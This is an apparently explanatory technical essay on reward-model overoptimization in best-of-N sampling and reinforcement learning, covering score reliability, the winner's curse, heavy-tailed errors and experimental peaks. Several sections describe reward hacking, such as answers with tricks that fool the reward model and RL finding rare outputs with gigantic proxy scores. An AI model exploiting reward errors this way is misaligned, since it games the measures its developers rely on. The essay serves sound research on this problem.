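If the errors in a reward model's scores are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, drawing more answers in best-of-N sampling always raises the expected true quality of the highest-scoring one, however unreliable the scores are. Low reliability makes the gain smaller and more expensive, so further optimization can be a waste of money.

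### From reliability to expected gain

Suppose the true quality of the possible answers to a question is normally distributed, and each answer's score is its quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero. The reliability r is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. The expected quality of the highest-scoring of N answers follows in three steps.

1. Draw N numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the expected value of the largest m_N. The top score is then, on average, m_N standard deviations above the mean score.
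2. Only part of that lead is real. Gao and colleagues give the expected quality of an answer with a known score: expected quality = average quality + r × (score − average score).
3. Error adds variance, so the standard deviation of the scores is the standard deviation of quality divided by √r. The winner's expected lead in quality is therefore r × m_N × (SD of quality) / √r, which simplifies to

expected gain = √r × m_N × (SD of quality)

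The second step is a regression formula that predicts an answer's quality from its score. If the average score is 50 and the reliability is 0.40, an answer that scores 70 has an expected quality of 58, because lucky errors account for 12 of its 20 extra points on average. The slope of the best prediction is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the scores. Since the error is unrelated to quality, that covariance is the variance of quality, and the slope equals the reliability, r. Gao and colleagues prove that the formula is exact for normal errors and approximately right for errors of any shape that stay within a very narrow range.

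The gains below are in standard deviations of quality. They are calculated for three reliabilities, which the normal model gives for a single rater at 63%, 73% and 81% agreement. A reward model's scores may be more or less reliable than a single rater's.

| Reliability | N = 4 (m = 1.03) | N = 16 (m = 1.77) | N = 64 (m = 2.34) | N = 1,024 (m = 3.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 1.48 | 2.05 |
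| 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.64 |
| 0.83 | 0.94 | 1.61 | 2.14 | 2.96 |

Quality keeps rising in every row, and it would also rise, from 0.10 to 0.32, in a row for a reliability of 0.01. The gain disappears only when reliability is exactly zero, and quality then stays flat instead of falling. Quality also stayed flat when Wu trained a reward model with half the labels reversed.

Expected quality can't fall, because a higher score always means higher expected quality, and a larger N makes a higher winning score more likely. Quality doesn't have to be normally distributed for this to hold. Suppose answers are either right or wrong, and scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups but a higher average for right answers. The odds that an answer is right still rise with its score. A fall in true quality is therefore evidence of some other kind of error. Gao and colleagues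 drew that conclusion when their gold scores fell. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) reports a similar fall on school math problems, where best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and dropped to 71.5% at N = 512.

Even systematic error need not make more optimization harmful. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) uses the same formula to model selection by fallible judges, and counts a judge's lasting biases as part of the error. If a judge's preference for a certain style is normally distributed across answers and unrelated to their quality, it lowers r like any other error, which slows the gain without reversing it. If errors depend on quality, the slope in the second step can turn negative, though Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that this can't happen in the all-normal case as long as quality varies more than the error does.

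How far the formula applies to real reward models depends mainly on the highest scores. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *BEACON* that one reward model's scores for answers to the same question were often roughly normal, with occasional very low outliers. But scores can look normal overall even if the errors in the highest scores are not normally distributed.

Animal breeders have long used the regression step, as the breeder's equation, to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit. This step, at least, has also passed a test with real language models. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models write four new versions of their own instructions per round, and picked the version that scored best on a set of test questions. The sets ranged from 8 to 256 questions, with larger random error in the smaller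 sets. They measured what share of the winner's lead over the round's average remained on other questions. The normal formula's prediction of that share was off by 0.064 on average, and was too optimistic where the rewrites' effects had heavy tails. With 16 test questions, between 1% and 51% of the lead remained.

### The price of low reliability in extra draws

A developer with less reliable scores can reach the same quality by drawing more answers. For large N, m_N is close to √(2 × ln N). Two reliabilities r and r′ then give equal gains when r × ln N = r′ × ln N′, so the number of draws needed at the lower reliability r′ is

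N′ = N^(r/r′)

By this rule, matching best-of-64 at a reliability of 0.83 would take about 5,600 draws at 0.40. Hu and Tang warn that the square-root approximation is poor for small N. At N = 4 it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* provides a better one, (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴, which gives these figures:

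| Target | Draws needed at reliability 0.66 | Draws needed at reliability 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 at 0.83 | about 26 | about 110 |
| Best-of-64 at 0.83 | about 140 | about 1,600 |

The simple rule exaggerates how many draws a developer needs, but that number still rises steeply as reliability falls. Each drop in reliability multiplies the number of draws by a larger factor when the developer wants higher quality.

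### A disappointing winner can still be an improvement

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average is 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, and the winner's true value is no higher than that option's. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the error on the best option, which averages zero.

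For best-of-N, the average overestimate is (1 − r) × m_N × (SD of the scores). It grows with N, but so does true quality. Suppose scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and reliability is 0.40:

| N | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| 16 | 68 | 57 | 11 |
| 64 | 73 | 59 | 14 |
| 1,024 | 82 | 63 | 19 |

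Raising N from 16 to 64 widens the gap between the winner's proxy score and its true quality, but the new winner is still two points better than the earlier one. Showing that a developer has optimized too hard therefore requires a fall in true quality, not just a widening gap.

A decision-maker can also choose well and still be disappointed. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* considers three options whose true values are one standard deviation of the estimation error apart. The option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice, but its estimate is still too high by 0.54 on average. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation.

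The older name, the winner's curse, comes from auctions, where overestimating loses money. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to a review that Arbuzov cites. A company that bids its own estimate of a lease's value overpays if the estimate is too high. Choosing a chatbot's answer by its score involves no such payment, so an overestimated score does harm only if someone relies on it for another decision.

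*Valuing Winners* (2026) makes the same distinction for randomized experiments and notes that regret depends only on which option one selects, not on its estimated value. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate toward its prior expected value. If all answers to a question have equally reliable scores and the same prior expected value, shrinking the estimates corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which answer wins.

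### When the alternative is better than a random draw

These gains are all measured against a single random answer. Random error can do harm when the developer already has something better than that. Hu and Tang analyze loops in which a system proposes changes to itself and keeps the highest-scoring change if it appears to beat the current version. Suppose every proposal is actually two points worse than the current version, and the measured differences have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of five points.

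| Proposals per round | Chance of accepting one | Average loss per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 0.7 points |
| 4 | 82% | 1.6 points |
| 16 | over 99% | 2.0 points |

More selection makes the result worse here, even though every accepted change looks like an improvement. Best-of-N avoids this problem because its first answer comes from the same distribution as the others.

The remedy is to demand a larger measured gain. If proposals vary in quality and errors are independent, the regression formula implies that a proposal is worth accepting only when its measured gain exceeds

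(average loss from a proposal) × (1 − r) / r

For an average loss of two points, the required gain is 3 points at a reliability of 0.40 and 18 points at 0.10.

Hu and Tang's experiments give clearer evidence of false gains than of harm. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the current instructions, depending on the setting. In a preregistered test on one task, loops that reused 16 test questions raised scores on those questions by 12.5 points, while accuracy on other questions fell by 0.6 points (standard error 0.7), a decline that could easily be due to chance. Over whole runs, stricter acceptance rules did no better than keeping whatever scored best. Reusing the same questions may explain this, because a current version that scored well partly by luck is harder to replace.

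### Where a cost creates a threshold

Extra draws use computing time and make the user wait. Each one adds less than the one before, so eventually another draw no longer justifies the extra computation and delay. Wan and colleagues show that the score minus a penalty for sampling first rises with N and then falls, even though nothing is wrong with the scores.

Suppose a developer would give up 0.01 standard deviations of quality to save one draw. The net gain from N draws is then √r × m_N − 0.01 × N.

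| Reliability | Best N | Net gain at best N | Net change from N = 16 to N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 27 | 0.99 | −0.11 |
| 0.66 | 33 | 1.36 | −0.01 |
| 0.83 | 37 | 1.57 | +0.05 |

The 48 extra draws carry a total penalty of 0.48 and add 0.58 × √r to quality, so they help overall only if the reliability r is above about 0.69. This threshold depends heavily on the penalty per draw. Halving the penalty lowers the threshold to about 0.17, while with twice the penalty even perfect scores wouldn't justify going from 16 draws to 64. The best N changes much less with reliability than the gain does.

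In this calculation, the winner's curse can do harm by leading a developer to overestimate the benefit of extra draws and pay for them. The winner's score rises 1/r times as much as its quality, or 2.5 times as much at a reliability of 0.40. A developer who took the rise in score at face value would put the benefit of the 48 extra draws at 0.91, when the true benefit is 0.37.

Drawing one answer at a time and stopping when the score is high enough gives a higher net gain than drawing a fixed number. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) sets the stopping score at the level where the expected improvement from another draw equals the penalty for making it. Unreliable scores require multiplying that improvement by r first. With a reliability of 0.40 and a penalty of 0.01 per draw, the rule stops at the first answer that scores at least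 1.76 standard deviations above average. This takes about 25 draws on average and raises the net gain from 0.99 to 1.11.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) shows that stopping this way saves nearly half the draws at the same average rank when the score distribution is known. Kalayci and colleagues had to estimate the distribution as they went and saved 15% to 35%. Wan and colleagues' stopping rule reached 54.0% accuracy on math problems with the model Qwen2.5-7B, using 6.5 draws on average, compared with 55.2% for best-of-32.

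Drift from the starting model can be a cost too, for instance if answers become less varied. In reinforcement learning with normal scores, raising the average score by δ standard deviations without changing the spread takes a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats. If training favors answers only according to their scores, the gain in quality is

√(2 × r × KL) × (SD of quality)

This also rises without limit at any reliability above zero. But if each nat of drift lowers quality by λ standard deviations, the net gain peaks at KL = r/(2λ²). When λ is 0.3, the best amount of drift is 2.2 nats for a reliability of 0.40 and 4.6 nats for 0.83. Because the best amount of drift is proportional to reliability, a developer who worries mainly about drift should respond to noisy scores much more strongly than one who worries only about the compute used for extra draws.

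## Which errors make true quality peak and then fall?

True quality falls when the answers with the highest proxy scores are worse than the answers just below them. Normally distributed errors that are unrelated to quality never cause this. Errors that are occasionally enormous can, and so can errors that are larger for bad answers than for good ones. Either kind can occur in a signal with high overall reliability.

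### What a flawed top percentile does to best-of-N

Suppose a developer could line up every possible answer to a question by proxy score, from rank u = 0 to rank u = 1, and knew the average true quality q(u) at each rank. This is the quality-by-rank curve. The winner of N draws has rank u with density N × u^(N−1), so the average true quality of best-of-N is

Q(N) = ∫ q(u) × N × u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1

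*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) starts from this identity, which implies that a larger N puts more weight on the top of the curve.

For example, let q(u) = u up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it. An answer at the 80th percentile has a quality of 0.80, but the top 1% are worthless, perhaps because they contain a trick that fools the reward model. If answers at the same rank are equally good, rank and quality correlate at 0.94, and the better of two random answers gets the higher score 98% of the time. The integral is N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1).

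| N | Winners from the top 1% of scores | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.81 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 69 | 50% | 0.488 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.08 |

Quality peaks near N = 10, and by N = 69 it is below that of a single random draw. The peak comes early because the benefit of another draw shrinks roughly as 1/N², while the chance that the new draw is a worthless answer with a top score stays at 1%. The two balance when N is about 10, the square root of 100. If only one answer in 10,000 were worthless but top-scoring, the peak would be near N = 100.

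Gui and colleagues also work out which part of the curve matters most for each extra draw. The next draw lifts the winner past rank u only if all N earlier draws fell below u and the new one lands above it, which has probability u^N × (1 − u). That probability is highest at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a 65th draw to 64 depends mostly on the curve around the 98.5th percentile.

### How many times can quality turn?

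*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible shapes for Q(N). It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall ("reward hacking"), or fall and then rise ("reward grokking"). The paper's theorem states that Q(N) changes direction at most once if true quality is bounded.

The theorem is too strong as stated. Gui and colleagues prove that Q(N) has no more turning points than q(u), so Q(N) has at most one peak if q(u) has a single peak, but it can turn twice if q(u) does. If the top 0.01% of answers in the example above have a quality of 1, Q(N) peaks at about 0.81, drops to about 0.05 near N = 460, and recovers to 0.99 by N = 50,000. The theorem's proof seems to fail because it applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with N. Few developers will ever draw 50,000 answers, so a single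 peak is still a reasonable working assumption, but it is an assumption about the shape of q(u).

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, find the same four shapes for answers that are either right or wrong. With two draws, the score matters only when one answer is right and the other wrong, so accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 exactly when a random right answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time. For large N, accuracy depends on whether right or wrong answers supply the highest scores. An agreement rate measured on random pairs is therefore good evidence about whether accuracy rises at N = 2, but almost no evidence about which answers supply the highest scores.

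### Why heavy tails bring quality back to average

A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than exponentially. Gui and colleagues' main theorem shows what this does to best-of-N when true quality is bounded and the error is independent of it:

- With normal errors, quality approaches the best possible value.
- With Laplace errors, whose density falls by a constant factor for each extra unit of error, quality levels off somewhere above average.
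- With heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, quality eventually returns to the average of the starting model.

To see why, suppose half of the answers are right, with quality 1, and half are wrong, with quality 0. Each answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. An answer that scores 8 is either right with an error of 7 or wrong with an error of 8. An error of 7 is about 1,800 times as common as an error of 8 under a normal distribution, about 4 times as common under a Laplace distribution, and only 1.7 times as common under a t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The table gives the resulting chance that an answer is right.

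| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Student's t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 | 97% | 80% | 74% |
| 8 | 99.9% | 80% | 63% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 80% | 55% |

Under heavy tails, an extreme score is weak evidence of quality because a very large error could have lifted a wrong answer almost as easily as a right one. At moderate scores, the t distribution does slightly better than the other two, which is why quality can rise before it falls. All three columns have the same error variance and therefore the same reliability, 0.20, so a developer could not use reliability alone to determine which column applied.

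When errors are independent, the quality-by-rank curve never falls, whatever mix of good and bad answers the model writes, if and only if the logarithm of the error's density is concave. This means that each further unit of error multiplies the density by the same factor as the last unit did, or a smaller one.

### Tails decide whether, correlation helps decide where

Gui and colleagues checked the theorem by simulating best-of-N up to N = 512 in 162 settings, which combined three distributions of quality, nine kinds of error, and six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95. The main 54 settings used a uniform distribution of quality, which meets the theorem's assumptions. In those settings, neither normal nor Laplace errors produced a clear fall in true quality at any correlation. Errors from the four t distributions with the heaviest tails, from 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom,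 produced a clear fall at every correlation.

Errors drawn from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom are also heavy-tailed, but quality was still rising at N = 512. It would eventually return to average, too slowly for any developer to notice. The theorem's three categories describe the limit of infinite sampling, and a given budget may never get near it.

For the heaviest tails (2.5 degrees of freedom), raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from N = 12 to N = 32 and shrank the fall between the peak and N = 512 from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations of quality. Because these errors are independent of quality, the two correlations correspond to reliabilities of 0.25 and 0.90. This large gain in reliability therefore increased the number of useful draws less than threefold. Thinner tails helped more. At a correlation of 0.95, going from 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom moved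 the peak from N = 32 to N = 128 and reduced the fall to 0.02 standard deviations.

From this, Gui and colleagues conclude that whether a peak exists depends on the tails, and where it is depends on correlation. But in one of their calculations, which uses right-or-wrong answers and t-distributed errors with three degrees of freedom, the best N is 11 at a reliability of about 0.08. It is still 11 when the errors become three times as large and reliability falls to about 0.01. So when scores are very noisy, the location of the peak depends on the shape of the tail, and the amount of noise mainly affects the peak's height.

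### When worse answers get noisier scores

A real reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the response. Good explanations of why the sky is blue resemble one another, so a reward model may score them all about the same. Bad explanations vary more, from gibberish, which the reward model will score low, to polished falsehoods, which it may score higher than true explanations.

If the spread of the errors depends on quality, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-N harmful. Gui and colleagues prove that as N grows, the winner's quality approaches the quality level with the widest spread of errors. If that is the worst level, best-of-N ends up returning the worst answers.

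Suppose half the answers are right. Their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

| N | Winner is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 16 | 61% |
| 64 | 50% |
| 1,024 | 21% |

With 64 draws there are typically 32 answers of each kind, and the highest of 32 normal draws is about 2.07 standard deviations above average. The best score is therefore about 3.07 among right answers and 3.10 among wrong ones. From 64 draws on, the wrong answers' wider spread outweighs the right answers' higher average.

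Yano and colleagues give a formula for the N at which this crossover happens:

N* = exp((difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

Here the formula gives about 7, but the crossover is at 64. The formula relies on an approximation that overstates the highest of a few draws, and Yano and colleagues offer it as a rough scale, not an exact optimum. It does show how sensitive the result is to the spread of the wrong answers. If their standard deviation were 1.25 instead of 1.5, N* would be about 3,000.

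Gui and colleagues also simulated this kind of error, making its spread about seven times as wide for the worst answers as for the best. At correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, quality peaked at N = 4, 6, 12 and 32. At 0.5, quality then fell by 1.94 standard deviations by N = 512. The best possible answer was 1.73 standard deviations above average, so best-of-512 must have been worse than a random draw. At 0.8, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.64, the scores had a ranking accuracy of 83%, but quality still fell by 0.60 standard deviations. At 0.9 and 0.95, no fall appeared by N = 512. When the errors instead varied most for the best answers, quality was highest at N = 512 for every correlation.

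True quality can peak and then fall even if the signal's errors aren't largest for the worst answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a signal that makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and scores all other answers without error. Quality is normally distributed, so about two thirds of answers get noisy scores. Although the errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and stricter selection brings the quality of the selected answers back to average.

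### Why the theorems disagree

Mathematical papers on Goodhart's law reach conclusions that seem to conflict, mostly because they make different assumptions about quality and error. Each row below describes what happens as selection gets stricter.

| Source | True quality | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent, power law | Rises, then returns to average |
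| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Power law | Independent, power law with a thinner tail than quality's | Keeps rising |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Uniform between 0 and 1 | Independent, log-normal | Rises, falls and rises again in a numerical calculation |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | No lower limit | Same mean and variance at every quality, but a thicker tail for worse answers | Falls without limit |
| *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* | Exponential, with a minimum of 0 | Power law, larger when quality is low | Falls to the minimum |

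The first two rows show why it matters whether quality is bounded. If quality has a heavier tail than the error, an extreme score most likely belongs to an extremely good answer. Gui and colleagues' simulations give limited support for this. Quality clearly fell in 17 of 54 settings when it followed a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, compared with 24 when it was uniform. A bound is the more natural assumption for chatbot answers, since an explanation of the sky can hardly be a thousand times better than a good one.

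The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed, so by Gui and colleagues' theorem, quality must eventually return to average. The second rise in the log-normal result must therefore either reverse later or come from inaccurate computation, a possibility that El-Mhamdi and Hoang raise themselves.

Their fourth result is the most worrying for anyone hoping to rule out harm by measuring errors. Even if a developer confirmed that the errors have no bias and the same variance at every level of quality, the highest scores could still belong to terrible answers.

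The claim accompanying the last row, that thinner-tailed errors make quality fall faster, is true when selection is measured by the minimum score an answer must reach. A minimum score of 100, for example, is much more selective when tails are thin. The difference disappears in this example when selection is measured by the number of draws, N, because the quality of best-of-N falls roughly as 2/N for large N, however thick the tail.

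### Heavy tails under a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning can exploit heavy tails in a way that best-of-N can't. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, there are new models with arbitrarily high average scores and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model. A penalty on KL divergence then offers no protection.

The proof uses a model that differs only slightly from the starting model. In it, answers that score above a high threshold t are more common and make up one in every t answers. This raises the average score by about 1 or more, since one answer in t gains at least roughly t points. The table gives the KL divergence this change requires for two kinds of tail.

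| t | Share above t is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | Share above t is e^(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 0.08 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.013 nats | 0.99 nats |

With a heavy tail, the same gain in score incurs a smaller penalty as t rises. At t = 1,000, the new model answers as the old one would 999 times in 1,000, and once in 1,000 it produces an answer with a gigantic score. If error accounts for those gigantic scores, average true quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the developer loses only the hoped-for improvement. With a light tail, the penalty does not shrink in this way. If the error is also independent of quality and quality has no upper limit, they prove that relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

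The theorem shows that a bad model exists but doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty weight, the score and the divergence will more likely both keep growing, and quality may grow too. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence, because once scores are high, making rare errors more extreme raises the average score with less divergence than improving ordinary answers does.

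Best-of-N can't make any group of answers more than N times as common, whereas the change at t = 1,000 makes the top answers a million times as common. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that if the share of scores above t shrinks like exp(−t^θ), the average score of best-of-N grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ), even when θ is below 1 and the tail is heavy. For reinforcement learning, they propose replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more strongly. In their experiments, this kept proxy scores closer to gold scores than a KL penalty did. But slow growth of the proxy score doesn't guarantee true quality, since independent heavy-tailed errors still bring the true quality of best-of-N answers back to average.

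### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, which was released in 2023. They had no separate measure of true quality to calculate errors from, but if errors were sometimes enormous, some scores should be too. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were the smaller model's scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random strings were heavy-tailed.

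They also searched directly for text that Starling would overrate. The highest-scoring string they found got 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary answers, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. If the model produced that string 1% of the time, KL divergence would rise by about 13 nats and the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might find a worse string.

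A sample of 16,000 can't rule out very rare errors, but they hardly matter for best-of-N. Gui and colleagues prove that if a share p of the scores contain errors of any size, Q(N) changes by at most N × p times the range of quality. If one score in 10,000 has such an error and N = 64, Q(N) changes by at most 0.64% of the range. Reinforcement learning has no comparable guarantee, because training can make a rare answer common.

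If errors are light-tailed, something else must have made true quality fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues think the cause is dependence between error and quality, perhaps because training toward high scores brings out features that the reward model scores highly but people don't like. They acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the ones they tested. Dependence seems the better explanation because the measured scores look light-tailed, but the evidence for it is indirect. Testing it would require true-quality ratings for many top-scored answers, because a histogram of scores looks the same whether its spread comes from quality or from error.

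## Where does the peak fall in experiments?

The first experiments to measure a peak in true quality used error-free preference labels. Later experiments added wrong labels, which seem to lower the peak and make it come sooner. None of these experiments compared human raters of different reliability, so estimating where the peak falls for a given agreement rate still relies partly on calculation.

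### Overoptimization with perfect labels

Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model. A 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the gold model labeled 100,000 pairs. The answer with the higher gold score was always marked as better, so relabeling the pairs would have produced the same labels. Gao and colleagues set aside 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

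The gold model's labels have a reliability of 1. They are also valid by definition, because the experiment defines quality as the gold model's score. Any error must come from the proxy, which may be too small to imitate the gold model or trained on too few comparisons. Gold scores still rose and then fell as proxy scores increased.

One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows some answers that best-of-N picked using a 12-million-parameter proxy.

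| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-10 selected the right answer, but best-of-100 selected a wrong one. The decline doesn't continue in the later rows because results for a single question are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole answer slightly above the sponge answer, so its scores imperfectly reflect what a person would want.

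### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score, R, followed a simple formula for each method:

best-of-N: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

R is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. A larger a makes quality rise faster at first, and a larger b makes the curve bend down sooner. Both a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted those up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. It implies an infinitely steep rise at d = 0, which can't be right, but the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

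The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero.

- For best-of-N, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b) and its height is a²/(4b). Quality returns to the starting model's level at twice that d, or four times the KL divergence.
- For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b × log d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1) and its height is b × d. Quality returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

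Here are some peaks for illustrative values of a and b. For each method, the second row lowers b by a fifth.

| Method | a | b | KL at the peak | N at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4.0 nats | 147 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-N | 0.60 | 0.12 | 6.3 nats | about 1,400 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.25 | 16 nats | – | 1.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 0.20 | 55 nats | – | 1.48 |

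Raising b from 0.12 to 0.15 lowers the best N from 1,400 to 147, but the best-of-N curve is flat near its peak, so a developer doesn't need to locate the peak precisely. If b is 0.12, stopping at 147 draws reduces the gain from 0.75 to 0.72. If b is 0.15, continuing to 1,400 draws reduces the gain from 0.60 to 0.56.

In best-of-N, the peak moves toward N = 1 as *a* shrinks, and some optimization helps as long as *a* is above zero. Neither formula has a threshold at which optimization suddenly stops being worthwhile.

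### What reliability would do to the peak

Gao and colleagues think random error in the scores reduces *a*. They attribute *b* mostly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, which it scores less accurately. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

This interpretation makes it possible to estimate how reliability affects the peak. With normally distributed scores of reliability r and no other errors, the gain from best-of-N is roughly √(2r) × d, so a is about √(2r). The peak is then at a KL divergence of r/(2b²), the same formula as in the earlier calculation where drifting from the starting model had a cost. With b fixed at 0.3, this gives:

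| Reliability of the scores | KL at the peak | N at the peak | Gain at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 2.2 nats | 24 | 0.67 |
| 0.66 | 3.7 nats | 105 | 1.10 |
| 0.83 | 4.6 nats | 272 | 1.38 |

On these assumptions, halving the reliability halves both the height of the peak and the KL divergence at which it occurs. The weakest assumption is that b stays fixed. Noisy labels might also make the proxy worse on unfamiliar answers, which would raise b and move the peak to an even lower KL divergence. Gao and colleagues' results can't show whether this happens, because their labels had no noise.

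### What else moved the peak

Larger proxies had later peaks. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while the coefficient b fell steadily as they grew. The size of the model being optimized mattered much less. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

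Reinforcement learning used roughly ten times as much KL divergence as best-of-N, according to Lambert's reading of the curves, but its peak was higher. A penalty on KL divergence gave no more protection than stopping early. At any given divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

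There did seem to be something like a threshold in the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size barely beat chance, and optimizing against them achieved little. A proxy that guesses has an average loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686, while 8,000 lowered it to 0.655. Training four times on the same 2,000 gave 0.684, so the proxies needed more comparisons rather than more training. If a quarter of the labels had been wrong, the earlier rule for noisy labels suggests the threshold would have been around 8,000.

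Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict the benefit of collecting new labels during reinforcement learning. If a developer retrains the proxy at k evenly spaced stages, and a and b stay the same each time, the gain becomes

R = d × (a − b × log d + b × log k)

The new peak is at k times the old d and is k times as high. The peak can't keep growing indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail when the stages become too short. They did not test the prediction.

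### Reversing a quarter of the labels

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, both with correct labels and with 25% of them reversed. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their proxies had 44 million. They chose 25% because human raters often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons. But if all comparisons are equally hard, two raters who disagree that often are each wrong only about 15% of the time. A 25% error rate is closer to that of Anthropic's early data.

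With correct labels, Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing overoptimization in best-of-N, even with N as high as 12,500. They used noisy labels in their replication of Gao and colleagues' curves to make it visible. The noise apparently moved the peak to a smaller N, within the range they could test.

This is compatible with the earlier result that random error in the scores can't by itself make quality fall. The proxy's other errors would have caused a fall eventually, and noise can make it happen sooner by reducing a. Noise may also have increased b, since random flips made reward models rely more on length in Wu's corruption test. Fitting a and b at several noise levels would show how much each change contributes.

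Chance also affects where the peak falls. Coste and colleagues trained five proxies on identical labels, changing only the initial values of the output layer and the order of the data. Even with correct labels, some proxies were overoptimized and others, including the one with the worst loss on held-out comparisons, were not. Two developers could therefore find different peaks even with the same labels.

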